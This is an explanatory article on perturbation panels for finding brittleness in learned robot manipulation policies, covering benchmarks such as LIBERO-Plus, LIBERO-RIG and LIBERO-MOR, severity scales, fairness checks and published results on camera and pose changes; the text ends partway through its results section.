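# Perturbation panels for finding brittleness in robot policies before deployment

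## What a perturbation panel is, and what an ordinary success rate leaves out

A perturbation panel is a set of tests for a robot controlled by a learned policy. The robot repeats one task many times while testers deliberately change conditions such as the camera position, the lighting, an object's position or the delay between a command and the movement. They count how often the robot finishes the task under each combination of conditions. The aim is to find brittleness before deployment. A policy is brittle if its success rate falls sharply under a change that the robot can expect to meet and that leaves the task solvable. The usual test measures a single success rate under conditions close to those in training, so it gives almost no information about brittleness.

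### How a robot learns a task from demonstrations

At a hypothetical packing station, one arm takes cups from a tray and stands them in a carton. One fixed camera views the station and another is mounted on the arm's wrist. An operator types the instruction "put the cup in the carton". The policy is the trained program that turns the two images, the sensed state of the arm and the instruction into movements. It works in a loop, which *Physical AI* (Gao, Gautam and colleagues, 2026) describes for robots in general. Sensors supply observations, the policy selects an action, the motors carry it out, and the sensors then observe the changed scene. The arm packs the cup in 95% of attempts when the station is set up as it was during training.

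Policies like this one usually come from imitation learning. A person steers the arm through the task many times while a computer records what the sensors reported and which command the person gave. Behaviour cloning, the plainest version, treats these recordings as a regression problem, as the textbook *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (2026) sets out. For a single task, training looks for the policy π that solves

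$$\min_{\pi}\ \mathbb{E}_{(o,a)\sim D}\Big[\sum_{t}\mathcal{L}\big(\pi(o_{\le t}),\,a_t\big)\Big]$$

where D is the set of demonstrations, o≤t is everything observed up to time t, a_t is the command the person gave at that moment, and L is a penalty for the difference between the policy's output and that command. The sum runs only over situations that occur in D. If the fixed camera always hung in one place during the demonstrations, the formula puts no direct constraint on what the policy does when the camera hangs ten centimetres to the left. Mistakes also compound, as *Scaling Trusted Autonomy* (2026) explains: after one early slip the arm may find itself in a position that hardly appears in the demonstrations, and there it is more likely to slip again.

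Many current policies are vision-language-action (VLA) models, a term that appears in the title of *RT-2* (Brohan, Brown and colleagues, 2023). Developers make a VLA model by taking a large model pretrained on images and text and training it further on robot demonstrations so that it outputs robot actions. It typically predicts a "chunk" of several actions at once (*Hermite Curves as Trajectory Priors for Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) surveys the methods). The robot executes some or all of the chunk before the policy receives a new image. The pretraining helps with unfamiliar words and objects, but *Colosseum V2* (Morgan, Oh and colleagues, 2026) points out that the vision and language parts are trained on vast and varied data, while comparatively little robot data shapes the movements. A VLA model may therefore recognise a new cup and still fail to pick it up. General-purpose models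 can also serve as policies. *An Unexpected Robot Policy* (2026) reports tests in which OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra controlled a robot directly.

### The ordinary score

An episode is one attempt at one task, from reset to success, failure or time limit. The success rate is the share of episodes that end with the task done. Most published success rates for VLA models come from LIBERO, a set of 130 simulated tasks for a robot arm. Liu, Zhu and colleagues originally built it to study robots that learn one task after another (*LIBERO*, 2023). Each task comes with 50 human demonstrations and a goal that the simulator can check, such as "this object is in that basket". Researchers now mostly use 40 of the tasks, in four groups of ten: Spatial, Object, Goal and Long. *MINERVA* (2026) gives the common protocol as 50 episodes per task, or 2,000 in all.

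Policies already score close to the maximum on that test. In *IndustrialVLA-Bench*, Wang, Rao and colleagues (2026) ran six released policies, which all scored between 96.5% and 98.1%. Small models can also score high. *MINERVA* describes a policy that reached 95.05% with 0.54 million parameters, several thousand times fewer than the leading VLA model π0.5.

One reason is that little changes between episodes. *Success Rates Are Not Model Properties* (Ide, Nishizawa and colleagues, 2026) measured the starting positions in the Object group. In six of its ten tasks, the object to pick up is in the same position in all 50 standard starts, and in the other four its position varies by at most 1.9 cm. All of these positions lie within 5 mm of positions in the training demonstrations, so a policy that had only memorised where to reach could score well.

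To see whether some policies had done something like this, Ide and colleagues moved only the target object, by 4 to 12 cm. They kept only the new positions where a separate VLA model still succeeded at least three times in four, as evidence that the task was solvable there. X-VLA and π0.5 have nearly the same standard success rate (97.8% and 98.2%), but at the new positions they succeeded 22.1% and 89.5% of the time. In one task, an 8 cm shift took X-VLA from succeeding in every episode to failing in every episode.

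The standard score can also stand still while a policy gets worse. When the same researchers trained π0.5 further on one of the tasks, its standard score stayed at 100% and its success at the moved positions fell from 93.3% to 34.7%. And even the standard score depends on settings that seldom appear beside it. One and the same copy of π0.5 scored 85.7% on the Object tasks when it executed fifty actions between observations, and 98.2% when it executed ten. Ide and colleagues conclude that a success rate belongs to a model together with its test conditions. They write it as

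$$S(m,c)=\mathbb{E}[\,Y \mid m,c\,]$$

where m is the model, c the conditions, and Y is 1 for a successful episode and 0 for a failed one.

### From one score to many

Researchers had begun to break the single score down by factor some years earlier. KitchenShift, a 2021 benchmark, changed seven factors in three simulated kitchen tasks. *Decomposing the Generalization Gap in Imitation Learning for Visual Robotic Manipulation* (Xie, Lee and colleagues, 2023) applied the factor-by-factor method to a real robot. The policy picked up objects in 91.7% of trials in the familiar setting, 88.9% with new backgrounds and 45.8% with the camera turned. The paper also introduced Factor World, a simulated set of 19 tasks with 11 adjustable factors. *THE COLOSSEUM* (Pumacay, Singh and colleagues, 2024) set up a public contest with fixed rules. Entrants train on 100 unperturbed demonstrations for each of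 20 tasks, test under 14 factors with 25 episodes per test set, and are ranked by how much their success rate changes. Perturbed versions of LIBERO followed, including *LIBERO-Plus* (Fei, Wang and colleagues, 2025), which varied seven kinds of condition, from camera viewpoint to the wording of the instruction.

### The panel in symbols

Hold the policy fixed and write s(c) for its success rate in condition c. A condition is one cell of the panel: a task with a stated level for every factor. The nominal condition is the unperturbed set-up, close to the one in which people collected the training data. A perturbation panel is then a list of conditions, the nominal one among them, with a number of episodes and a scoring rule for each. Testers estimate s(c) by dividing successes by episodes, and compare it with the nominal rate in two ways:

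$$\text{drop}(c)=s(\text{nominal})-s(c),\qquad \text{retention}(c)=\frac{s(c)}{s(\text{nominal})}$$

Papers use different names for these measures. Xie and colleagues call the drop the "generalization gap", and THE COLOSSEUM uses the percentage change, which is the retention ratio minus one.

The drop in success and the share of success retained can rank the same policies in opposite orders. *LIBERO-MOR* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested seven policies under 22 perturbations. AVA-VLA's success rate fell from 95.00% to an average of 49.67%, and UniVLA's fell from 79.00% to 39.68%. AVA-VLA had the larger drop, 45 points against 39, but it kept a larger share of its nominal success, 52.3% against 50.2%. A buyer who cares about cups left unpacked needs s(c) itself, while the drop and the retention ratio help to locate the weakness. The retention ratio also doesn't establish how individual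 episodes changed, since a perturbation can turn some failures into successes while it turns more successes into failures.

Pumacay and colleagues define a perturbation as a change in the distribution of inputs, p(x_test) ≠ p(x_train), that leaves the right action for any given input the same, p(y_test | x_test) = p(y_train | x_train). This covers a repainted table but not an arm whose calibration has slipped, because there the images stay the same while the right command changes. *A Taxonomy for Evaluating Generalist Robot Manipulation Policies* (Gao, Belkhale and colleagues, 2025) defines a perturbation more broadly, as any function that turns a base task into a new task. It may alter what the robot sees, the instruction it receives or the behaviour an expert would need. This definition covers the slipped calibration, but it also allows new goals, such as putting the carrot in the sink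 instead of on a plate. A panel, as the term is used here, keeps the goal fixed, so that a drop in success points to the changed condition as the cause.

Suppose two policies are candidates for the packing station, and each packs 95% of cups in the nominal condition. The figures below are invented.

| Condition | Policy A: success | Drop (points) | Retention | Policy B: success | Drop (points) | Retention |
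|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nominal | 95% | – | – | 95% | – | – |
| Fixed camera turned by 10° | 50% | 45 | 53% | 90% | 5 | 95% |
| Dimmer light | 80% | 15 | 84% | 92% | 3 | 97% |
| Commands delayed | 90% | 5 | 95% | 45% | 50 | 47% |
| Instruction reworded | 92% | 3 | 97% | 85% | 10 | 89% |
| Mean of the four changes | 78% | 17 | 82% | 78% | 17 | 82% |

The two policies have the same nominal score and the same average over the perturbed conditions, but they need different stations. Policy A needs a camera mount that nobody can knock, while Policy B tolerates a turned camera but should not run over a slow network. A policy's sensitivity profile is how much each factor hurts it relative to the other factors, and averaging hides this. The average also depends on which perturbations the designers include. In LIBERO-MOR, ten of the 22 perturbations affect vision and two affect the physical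 scene, so vision has five times the weight of the physical scene in the overall figure.

Real policies differ in this way too. Wang and colleagues tested GR00T-N1.7, a VLA model, and FastWAM, a "world-action model", which learns to predict video alongside actions. On standard LIBERO, GR00T-N1.7 scored 97.9% and FastWAM 96.6%. With changed camera views, GR00T-N1.7 led by 64.4% to 44.7%, but with LIBERO-Plus's changes to the arm's starting pose, FastWAM led by 72.0% to 38.4%. *Training Reasoning Models in Simulation to Natively Use Real Robots* (2026) reports a similar reversal. A version of π0.5 succeeded in 96.0% of episodes with restyled objects and 20.8% with the objects' positions swapped, while the paper's own model succeeded in 60.2% and 57.5%.

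A success rate also leaves out how the robot completed the task. An arm that scrapes the cup along the carton's edge before the cup drops in scores the same as one that places it cleanly. *Is Success All You Need?* (2026) therefore examines only successful episodes to see whether perturbations changed how the robot moved. Its survey of earlier work lists five evaluations that perturb conditions, none of which measures movement. A panel can include such measures as long as the testers write them into the scoring rule beforehand.

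### Training variation, attack and monitoring

Engineers often use domain randomisation, which means varying lighting, textures or camera positions while producing training data. A perturbation panel may vary the same factors, but it measures a fixed policy, whereas randomisation changes the policy. Chen and colleagues, for example, apply their perturbations only during evaluation. Success in a condition that training covered is weak evidence of success in conditions that it did not. *LIBERO-RIG* (Cui, Wang and colleagues, 2026) compared a policy trained on LIBERO-Plus's perturbations with one of the same design without that training. The extra training helped when the fixed camera was moved or turned, but on the other factors, including a miscalibrated arm, the two policies stayed within 2 percentage points of each other.

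A perturbation panel tests every candidate policy under the same conditions, chosen from what the robot is likely to encounter. An adversarial attack instead searches for an input that makes one particular policy fail. Similar searches are also used for legitimate testing. Adaptive stress testing, which *ROBOGATE* (2026) describes, uses reinforcement learning to find the most likely sequences of events that end in failure. Such a search can find a weakness that nobody thought to list, but it does not give a success rate for each condition a station will meet, and the failures it finds are a poor basis for comparing policies. *Search-based Robustness Testing of Laptop Refurbishing Robotic Software* (2026) generated image changes that made a robot's vision models fail, and found that changes made for one model could also work well against a second, even when changes made for the second did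 not work against the first. A test set built from one model's failures may therefore be unfairly hard for some competing models and too easy for others.

A run-time monitor watches each episode while the robot is working and intervenes when the episode seems to be going wrong. The system in *Back on Track* (2026), which couples a monitor to a planner, rescued 211 episodes that the policy alone would have failed and spoiled 38 that it would have finished. A perturbation panel cannot rescue an episode in progress, but unlike a monitor, it can show a buyer before deployment which changes the policy will survive. The two work together well enough. When *Back on Track* made its perturbations 50% larger to test the system, the monitor and planner added 18 percentage points in the hardest case, where the policy alone succeeded in 44.5% of episodes. If the packing station will run with a monitor,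 the panel should test the policy both with and without it.

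## Choosing what to change, how far, and checking that each test is fair

A panel can reveal a weakness only if its designers included the relevant factor. If nobody at the packing station thinks to test a slow network, the results will not distinguish Policy B, which fails when commands arrive late, from a policy that tolerates delay. A test also can't distinguish policies if the change is so small that they all pass or so large that the task becomes impossible.

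### Sorting changes by what they affect

Gao and colleagues sort perturbations by the three things that their definition allows to change: the image, the instruction and the behaviour an expert would need. They call such changes visual, semantic and behavioural. Write τ for the base task, τ′ for the changed one, o₀ for the first image, ℓ for the instruction and π_E for the actions of an expert. Then the change is

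$$\text{visual if } p_{\tau}(o_0)\neq p_{\tau'}(o_0),\qquad \text{semantic if } \ell_{\tau}\neq \ell_{\tau'},\qquad \text{behavioural if } \pi_E^{\tau}\neq \pi_E^{\tau'}$$

A change can meet one, two or all three of these conditions, which gives 2³ − 1 = 7 categories. Each category contains axes, 22 in all, and each axis contains factors. A factor groups perturbations that affect the task in a similar way. For example, all the ways of altering the lamps belong to the factor "lighting", and lighting, blur and contrast together form the axis "image augmentations". This table gives examples of the scheme for the packing station.

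| Category | Axes | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Visual | 4 | The table has a new colour |
| Semantic | 5 | "Place the cup in the carton" |
| Behavioural | 2 | The cup is heavier but looks the same |
| Visual and behavioural | 5 | The tray stands 4 cm to the left |
| Semantic and behavioural | 4 | "Slowly put the cup in the carton" |
| Visual and semantic | 1 | The cup is blue, and the instruction now says "blue" where it said "red" |
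| All three | 1 | A bowl replaces the cup, and the instruction says so |

The categories help diagnose failures. When a policy fails after a purely visual change, the movements it learned would still have worked, so the problem is probably in how it interprets the image. A heavier cup, by contrast, looks the same but needs a firmer grip. Most of the semantic-and-behavioural axes give the robot a new goal, so they aren't useful in a panel.

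The scheme also does not fully cover faults in the arm itself. Its two purely behavioural axes concern hidden properties of objects and the scene, such as mass and surface friction. Neither covers an arm that executes its commands late or at a slight angle, although an expert would have to compensate for both. A false reading of the arm's own position falls outside all seven categories, because it reaches the policy through neither the image nor the instruction. Gao and colleagues note that the scheme can be extended to other inputs, such as touch or sound. Adding a fourth channel would raise the number of categories to 15.

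### What existing benchmarks change

Fei and colleagues built LIBERO-Plus around seven dimensions: object layout, camera viewpoint, the arm's starting pose, the instruction, light, background texture and image noise. They report dividing these into 21 components, but their appendix lists 20. Sixteen of the 20 alter the scene or its image. Four of these are for light (colour, direction, highlights and shadows), and five are for image noise, including motion blur and fog. Three other components change the instruction's wording, and one slightly changes the robot's starting joint angles.

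LIBERO-RIG instead leaves every task as it is and changes only the robot's hardware and setup. Cui and colleagues classify its eleven factors by whether they change the camera images when the arm and the objects stay still. An observable fault changes at least one image, while a latent fault changes none and affects only how the robot executes commands or what it reports about itself.

| Type | Factors in LIBERO-RIG |
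|---|---|
| Observable | Fixed camera's orientation, position and field of view; wrist camera's mount; position of the robot's base; table height |
| Weakly observable | Size of the gripper pads, which shows only in close views from the wrist |
| Latent | Commands rotated about the vertical axis; commands too strong or too weak; control loop at the wrong rate; noise in the reported hand position |

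Any panel should include latent faults because nobody can see them before they cause a failure. If the calibration has slipped, for example, an engineer reviewing the station's camera feed will find nothing wrong until the robot's hand closes beside the cup.

Chen and colleagues sort LIBERO-MOR's 22 perturbations by where they enter the robot's sensing and acting loop: ten in vision, four in language, three in the arm's readings of its own position, three in the execution of actions and two in the environment. Each represents something that happens in deployment. For example, compressed images represent a poor connection, and typing errors represent faulty speech recognition. The execution faults are random noise on each command; a delay of one, three or five control steps; and the loss of 5%, 10% or 20% of commands. The environment group includes objects whose mass and friction range from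 half to twice their normal values.

Whether a panel should include delay is disputed. Cui and colleagues found in a pilot that delay was the most destructive fault they tried. A delay of 400 milliseconds cut the success rate of OpenVLA-OFT, a VLA model, from 97% to 1%. They left delay out of the score because software around the policy can remove the problem by waiting until the arm has settled before requesting a new plan. In their view, the test therefore measures that software and not the model. Leaving delay out is reasonable for a public comparison of models, but the operator of a packing station buys the model and the software together. Waiting also works only if nothing in the scene moves by itself, so it would fail if the cups arrived on a conveyor belt. The operator should test delay with the control software that the station will run.

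Random noise on commands is also a poor imitation of a worn robot, as Lee, Baek and colleagues (2026), in *Taming VLAs Under Robot Execution Errors*, point out. Real errors depend on the arm's pose and on its recent movements, and the same error has different effects at the shoulder and at the elbow. Their simulated benchmark, RoboStress, therefore introduces faults joint by joint, using four established models from robot mechanics. Friction resists motion most strongly near zero speed, so small commands may hardly move the arm. Errors in gravity compensation are a fraction of the torque needed to hold the arm up, which varies with the pose. Compliance makes a joint bend under load and sometimes oscillate. Backlash comes from slack between gear teeth. If q^m is the motor's angle, q^l the angle of the arm segment it drives and B half the width of the slack, then

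$$q^l_t=\begin{cases}q^m_t-B & \text{if } q^m_t-q^l_{t-1}>B\\ q^m_t+B & \text{if } q^m_t-q^l_{t-1}<-B\\ q^l_{t-1} & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

When the motor reverses, it has to cross the whole gap of 2B before the arm follows. The error therefore depends on which way the joint last moved, unlike independent random noise.

Lee and colleagues combine the four models into seven scenarios with physical causes. In the heavy-payload scenario, gravity errors and compliance increase while the gripper holds an object. Two scenarios imitate a robot whose temperature changes, with friction or backlash growing steadily through the episode. Another represents worn gears, and the last three represent worn gears and bearings in all the joints, only the three nearest the base, or only the elbow. This format is convenient for designers because a maintenance engineer can say whether a gearbox is old,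 but probably not how much noise to add to a command.

All these perturbations are either present from the start or come from the robot itself. A change in the scene during an episode tests the policy differently, because the policy has already acted on what it saw before. *LIBERO-MAX* (Zhang, Jin and colleagues, 2026) tests eight such changes: the object to pick up moves, the place to put it moves, the camera shifts, the lighting changes, noise begins, the scene's visual theme changes, distracting objects appear, or an obstacle appears. Each change happens once, when the robot's hand first comes near the object, and then persists.

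The comparison needs care, because two runs of the same task can drift apart before anything has happened. Zhang and colleagues therefore record one run without the event, restore the same initial state, replay exactly the same actions up to the trigger and only then introduce the event. With Y⁰ for success without the event and Y¹ for success with it, the estimated effect over N pairs is

$$\hat{\Delta}=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\left(Y^1_i-Y^0_i\right)$$

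The benchmark has 8,000 pairs, 1,000 for each event. Depending on the policy, the event occurs and the policy receives a new image afterwards in 87.7% to 96.6% of cases. The remaining cases still count in the success rate. If a policy never gets near the cup, moving the cup can't lower its success rate, so a panel with events of this kind should report how often each event took place.

### From a site survey to a list

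To choose from published lists of possible variations those that matter at a particular station, a designer can borrow the idea of a "triggering condition" from the car industry standard ISO 21448 (2022). The standard deals with vehicles in which nothing has broken but whose design cannot cope with the circumstances, for example when a camera faces a low sun. A triggering condition is a circumstance that sets off the chain of events leading to dangerous behaviour.

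For a robot, it helps to write each triggering condition as a sentence with a condition, a limitation and a consequence. For example, the afternoon sun falls on the tray, the demonstrations all took place under lamps, and the arm misjudges the rim and knocks the cup over. The condition gives the factor to change, the limitation explains why the policy might be weak there, and the consequence shows how much failure the station can accept.

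To find conditions to test, a surveyor at the site follows the loop from camera to motor and asks at each point what could differ from the day of the demonstrations. The five groups in LIBERO-MOR make a usable checklist. The surveyor also takes measurements, which might include two weeks of records of the camera's angle each evening, the tray's position after each refill and the network delay. Maintenance logs and night-shift workers will reveal conditions that a daytime visitor would miss.

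A hazard analysis works backward from a harm, such as a crushed cup or a hand caught by the arm, to the conditions that could lead to it. It may find rare conditions that two weeks of records would miss, while a survey may find ordinary, harmless nuisances that stop the line ten times a day. Both depend on someone thinking of the condition, so the standard also directs manufacturers to search for dangerous scenarios they have not yet identified.

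### How far to move each factor

Each factor needs a scale of severity levels, and there are two main ways to build one. The first is to use physical units, as Cui and colleagues do. They rotate the fixed camera by 2, 5, 10, 15 or 25 degrees, split equally between pitch, yaw and roll, and vary the directions from episode to episode. They move the robot's base by 1 to 15 cm and turn it by 2 to 25 degrees, and they make commands 5% to 50% too strong or too weak. They start each scale low so that it includes the point where performance begins to fall, but they do not claim that the small steps match measured drift in real robots.

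A technician can act on results given in physical units. If a policy tolerates 5 degrees and fails at 10, the technician knows how firm the camera mount has to be. The scale also stays the same when better policies arrive. But a larger number doesn't always mean a harder test. Cui and colleagues assign levels to control rates in the order 25, 10, 50, 5 and 100 Hz, with training at 20 Hz, and warn readers to go by the rate, not the level.

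Fei and colleagues instead grade each test by how many of four reference models (OpenVLA-OFT, π0, π0-fast and UniVLA) solve it. Level 1 contains the tests that all four solved, level 2 those that three solved, and so on to level 5, which contains those that none solved. Each level is therefore harder for real policies than the one before, and nobody has to decide whether fog is worse than a moved camera.

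If the same runs are used for both grading and scoring, the four reference models must average 100% success at level 1, 75% at level 2, 50% at level 3, 25% at level 4 and 0% at level 5, whatever the perturbations are. A decline from level to level is therefore informative only for a policy that wasn't used in the grading. Level 5 is also ambiguous, because a test that all four models fail may be hard or impossible. The levels will also become outdated, because they depend on the weaknesses of the four models. For example, a modest turn of the camera can land in a high level simply because two of them handled camera changes poorly.

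Before the grading, Fei and colleagues filtered their tests. They generated 14,000 candidates and removed those that all or most of their baseline models solved, so that scores would not bunch at the top. They also balanced the remaining tests between components, which left 10,030. Suppose a policy solves a share s of the candidates, the filter removes a share r, and the policy had solved a share q of the removed ones. Its score on the rest is

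$$s'=\frac{s-rq}{1-r}$$

This is lower than s whenever q is greater than s. For example, if s = 80% and q = 97% (both invented values) and r = 28% (roughly the proportion that Fei and colleagues removed), the score drops to 73% without any change in the policy. In the actual benchmark, the balancing also affected the scores. After the filtering, OpenVLA-OFT's success rate fell from 59.7% to 56.4% with camera changes but rose from 85.8% to 88.7% with light changes. LIBERO-Plus scores can therefore be used to compare policies on a deliberately difficult set of tests, but not to estimate how often a robot would succeed if someone moved its camera at random.

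Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026) chose the perturbation levels in *RoboCasa-Shift* without running a policy. Their benchmark covers long household tasks in simulation, with three levels each for light, camera angle, the position of the robot's base and blur. They set the levels by rendering images and checking that the simulator could start from the changed state, then froze the values. They also reused each random draw for camera angle and base position across levels. If the camera turns slightly to the left at level 1, it turns further to the left at level 3, so the difference between the two results comes from the size of the turn rather than its direction.

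Even so, "level 3" means little outside its own benchmark, as a single factor shows.

| Benchmark | Number of levels | Turn of the fixed camera at level 3 |
|---|---|---|
| LIBERO-RIG (Cui and colleagues) | 5 | 10° in every episode |
| LIBERO-MOR (Chen and colleagues) | 3 | Up to 15°, with a shift of up to 5 cm |
| RoboCasa-Shift (Wang and colleagues) | 3 | Up to 10° in yaw and pitch |
| LIBERO-Plus (Fei and colleagues) | 5 | Whichever turns two of the four reference models survived |

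Levels also can't be compared between factors within one benchmark, because no common scale relates a 10-degree camera turn to commands that are 20% too strong. Cui and colleagues state this limitation, but they also rank their eleven factors by success at level 3. The ranking is correct for the values they chose, but it might well have been different if they had stopped the camera scale at 10 degrees and extended the others.

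The station can make levels comparable across different kinds of change by tying them to frequency. Level 1 could be a change that the survey found every week, level 2 one that occurs about once a month, and level 3 the worst that staff remember from the past year. Ten degrees of camera turn and a quarter-second delay can then be compared by how often the robot will meet them. If a policy fails at level 1 for delay but only at level 3 for camera angle, the station should fix the network delay first, other things being equal.

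### Checking that each test is fair

A low success rate counts against the policy only if the test was fair, which requires at least that the task can still be done. To check this for the rotated commands, Cui and colleagues replayed human demonstrations with the opposite rotation added to cancel the fault. The replays succeeded at 93% to 107% of their normal rate, with 20 replays for each group of tasks, so a controller that corrected for the rotation could still do the tasks.

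Other faults have no such simple inverse. When the researchers replayed demonstrations at a different control rate, even mild settings looked impossible, but only because the replay couldn't react to the arm's actual position. They replaced it with a scripted controller that checks the arm's true position at every step, but this still failed to certify 30 combinations of task group and fault. Policies solved some episodes in all 30, often more than the scripted controller had. A single reliable success proves that a task is possible, but a failed check of this kind proves nothing. For the same reason, Ide and colleagues used a second policy to show that tasks were possible.

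Cui and colleagues at first dropped the 30 doubtful combinations. They found that this raised every score, helped the weaker models most and reversed the order of π0 and π0.5 on table height. In the end they kept all the tests and published their doubts alongside them. At a real station, the simplest way to check that a test is fair is to have a person steer the arm through the perturbed task while looking only at the camera images.

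It matters to check each test from the images alone because a moved camera may no longer show the goal. Cui and colleagues replayed a demonstration of each task under every camera direction and counted the pixels belonging to each relevant object. In 5% of the camera episodes, at least one such object was almost never visible. But hidden objects did not explain the large drops in success. In one group of tasks with a strongly displaced camera, OpenVLA-OFT succeeded only 23% of the time, even though no relevant object was hidden in any episode.

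The task must also keep its meaning. When Fei and colleagues move an object, they preserve the relations in the instruction, so "the bowl next to the cookie box" is still next to the cookie box. Rewording is riskier, and one of their rewritten instructions describes a plate as "the flat surface used for holding food", a phrase few operators would ever type. LIBERO-MOR goes further by making instructions ambiguous. At the strongest level, each distinguishing attribute or relation is deleted with a probability of 92%, but only the original result still counts as success. If two cups are on the tray and the word "red" is deleted, a policy that picks the wrong cup has only guessed wrong. Designers who want to study ambiguity could instead score whether the robot stops and asks.

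A perturbation must also reach the policy. Two of the models that Cui and colleagues tested, NORA and MolmoAct, don't take the arm's reported position as input, so adding noise to it did not change their success rates. The results should list such tests as "not applicable", because a reader could easily mistake an unchanged score for robustness.

The opposite error is a drop caused by the test software. Some results in LIBERO-MOR should be checked for this. π0.5 succeeds in 97.0% of normal episodes but in only 74.5% when the images go through JPEG compression at quality 90, which a person would barely notice. Its success rate is 74.0% with very faint image noise, 74.0% with a 10% change in light, and 76.0% with tiny errors in the reported joint angles. With distracting objects on the table, its success rate rises from 75.5% with one object to 93.0% with five. GR00T-N1.7 falls from 95.0% to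 66.0% under the same faint noise.

Such different disturbances may reduce performance by about the same amount because the policies really are this delicate, or because of a fault in a software step that all perturbed runs share. A fault like that would also make LIBERO-MOR's overall drops too large. Testers can check for it by running the perturbation software at zero strength, which should give the same result as the nominal condition. Even a sound set-up may show small discrepancies. NORA doesn't use the wrist camera, but 30 of 2,000 outcomes changed when Cui and colleagues moved it, so they don't interpret any difference of that size.

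A manifest is a file, written before any policy runs, that lists the starting positions, exact perturbation and random seed for every episode. LIBERO-RIG's manifest, which has 107,000 entries, gives every policy the same tests and prevents anyone from replacing an inconvenient test later. Zhang and colleagues likewise chose their cases without looking at how any policy performed. For policies that choose their actions partly at random, the policy's own seed also matters. Wang and colleagues, working on RoboCasa-Shift, found that without a shared seed the same policy produced different actions from the same start, even with no perturbation.

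Matched runs also reveal effects that don't show up in average success rates. In one of RoboCasa-Shift's camera conditions, 8 of the 80 matched episodes had a different outcome, but the success rate stayed the same because four went from success to failure and four from failure to success.

A panel also needs tasks that the policy can already do. If a robot packs only one cup in ten under normal conditions, a perturbation can barely lower its success rate. Wang and colleagues screened 16 tasks with GR00T N1.5, a VLA model. They ran each task ten times, discarded those with three successes or fewer, and extended the others to 20 runs. They kept only the four tasks with at least 12 successes. Two other policies had one and two successes in 40 runs, and the researchers did not test them further.

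After screening, the results describe robustness only on tasks that this policy does well. A task can also pass screening by luck. If its true success rate is 50%, the policy will still succeed in 12 or more of 20 episodes about one time in four. Its later scores would then look like a decline even if the perturbation had no effect. Testers can avoid this by measuring the nominal condition again on episodes not used for screening.

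The last thing to check is the rule or program that decides whether an episode succeeded. Bagherieh, Appiah Balaji and colleagues (2026), in *On Agentic Manipulation Policies*, examined this on RoboLab-120, a simulated benchmark of 120 tasks. They let general-purpose AI models control a robot arm directly and looked for the cause of each failure in 1,200 episodes per model.

| | Gemini 4 Argon | Opus 5.5 |
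|---|---|---|
| Failed episodes | 173 | 206 |
| Object too awkward or heavy for a standard grasp | 77 | 101 |
| Success check rejected a correct result | 44 | 34 |
| Total traced to the benchmark | 121 (70%) | 135 (66%) |

About two thirds of the failures thus came from the benchmark. On the 95 tasks without such defects, Gemini 4 Argon succeeded in 96.2% of episodes. These researchers were judging their own system's failures, which gave them a reason to be generous. The larger group is also debatable, because the robot sometimes lifted the awkward objects with an unusual grasp, so at least some of those tasks were hard but possible. The faulty success checks are more clear-cut, and LIBERO has them too. Its instruction to push a plate to the front of the stove does not say which side the program regards as the front.

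The harm to a panel depends on whether the check's error rate varies between conditions. If the check rejects the same share f of correct results in every condition, each success rate is multiplied by 1 − f. The drop shrinks by the same factor, but the retention ratio stays the same. The error is more serious when the perturbation itself causes it. If someone moves the carton by 5 cm and the program still looks for the cup at the old coordinates, a perfect policy will appear to fail. Testers should therefore watch recordings of failures from every condition, including those of the policy they expect to win.

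### Six factors for the packing station

The following panel for the packing station tests each factor at three levels and is based on a hypothetical survey. The lighting levels follow RoboCasa-Shift, and the delays correspond to LIBERO-MOR's one, three and five control steps at 20 steps per second.

| Factor | Levels 1, 2 and 3 | Reason to include it | Check before use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed camera turned | 2°, 5°, 10° | The mount stands by a walkway, and people brush against it | Tray and carton stay in the picture |
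| Light dimmed | 80%, 60%, 40% of normal | A window supplies part of the light | A person can find the cup in the image |
| Tray shifted | 2, 4, 8 cm | Staff slide full trays in by hand | The arm can reach every cup |
| Commands delayed | 50, 150, 250 ms | The policy runs on a server that other machines share | The station's own control software is running |
| Commands rotated | 2°, 5°, 10° | A technician may enter the wrong mounting angle after a repair | A demonstration succeeds with the rotation cancelled |
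| Instruction reworded | A synonym; an irrelevant remark added; typing errors | Every operator types differently | Two people who read it choose the same cup and carton |

Camera angle, light and tray position are observable factors, while delay and rotation are latent. A list copied from LIBERO-Plus would include neither of the latent ones. The three forms of rewording don't form a scale, so their results should not be plotted as a curve. The tray shift stops at 8 cm, the distance at which X-VLA failed in one LIBERO task. Changing one factor at a time gives 18 perturbed conditions plus the nominal one. Testing every combination of six factors at four settings each would take 4⁶, or 4,096, conditions, so combinations need a separate plan.

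The designers should also write down which factors they left out and why. They might omit table height because the table is bolted to the floor, the camera's field of view because the lens is fixed, and worn gripper pads because maintenance replaces them each month. Each of these reasons can stop being true. If maintenance starts changing the pads only twice a year, the team can see from the note that it should add pad wear to the panel.

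## What panels have found in current policies, and the control runs that explain it

In published panels, moving the fixed camera or starting the arm from an unfamiliar pose usually lowers a policy's success rate the most, while changes in lighting now lower it very little. But a small drop doesn't prove that a policy is robust, because the policy may not use the disturbed input. Some teams have therefore added control runs, in which they remove or replace an input entirely to see whether the policy depended on it. Several of these runs change how the main results should be interpreted.

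### Camera and starting pose

Fei and colleagues ran ten policies on LIBERO-Plus. One of them, the VLA model π0, succeeded in 94.2% of unperturbed episodes. Its success rate fell to 15.8% when the camera moved and to 6.6% when the arm started from a different pose. Wang and colleagues later ran six newer policies on LIBERO-Plus for IndustrialVLA-Bench, three times each with different random seeds.

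| Changed factor | Ten policies run by Fei and colleagues: mean success (range) | Six newer policies run by Wang and colleagues: mean success (range) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 90.6% (76.5–97.6) | 97.4% (96.5–98.1) |
| Camera viewpoint | 28.5% (0.3–66.4) | 58.3% (40.2–72.7) |
| Arm's starting pose | 30.5% (4.1–50.3) | 60.4% (38.4–75.1) |
| Image noise | 50.8% (12.2–79.4) | 82.5% (67.2–90.2) |
| Object layout | 60.9% (31.6–77.1) | 80.0% (74.9–86.5) |
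| Light | 61.0% (4.4–91.6) | 95.4% (93.7–98.5) |
| Wording of the instruction | 65.3% (26.8–83.6) | 84.3% (67.0–91.1) |
| Background | 67.5% (14.5–92.5) | 87.8% (66.6–95.8) |

The two columns are not strictly comparable because only the newer policies were run on the filtered set of tests. However, filtering changed OpenVLA-OFT's camera and light results by far less than the differences in the table.

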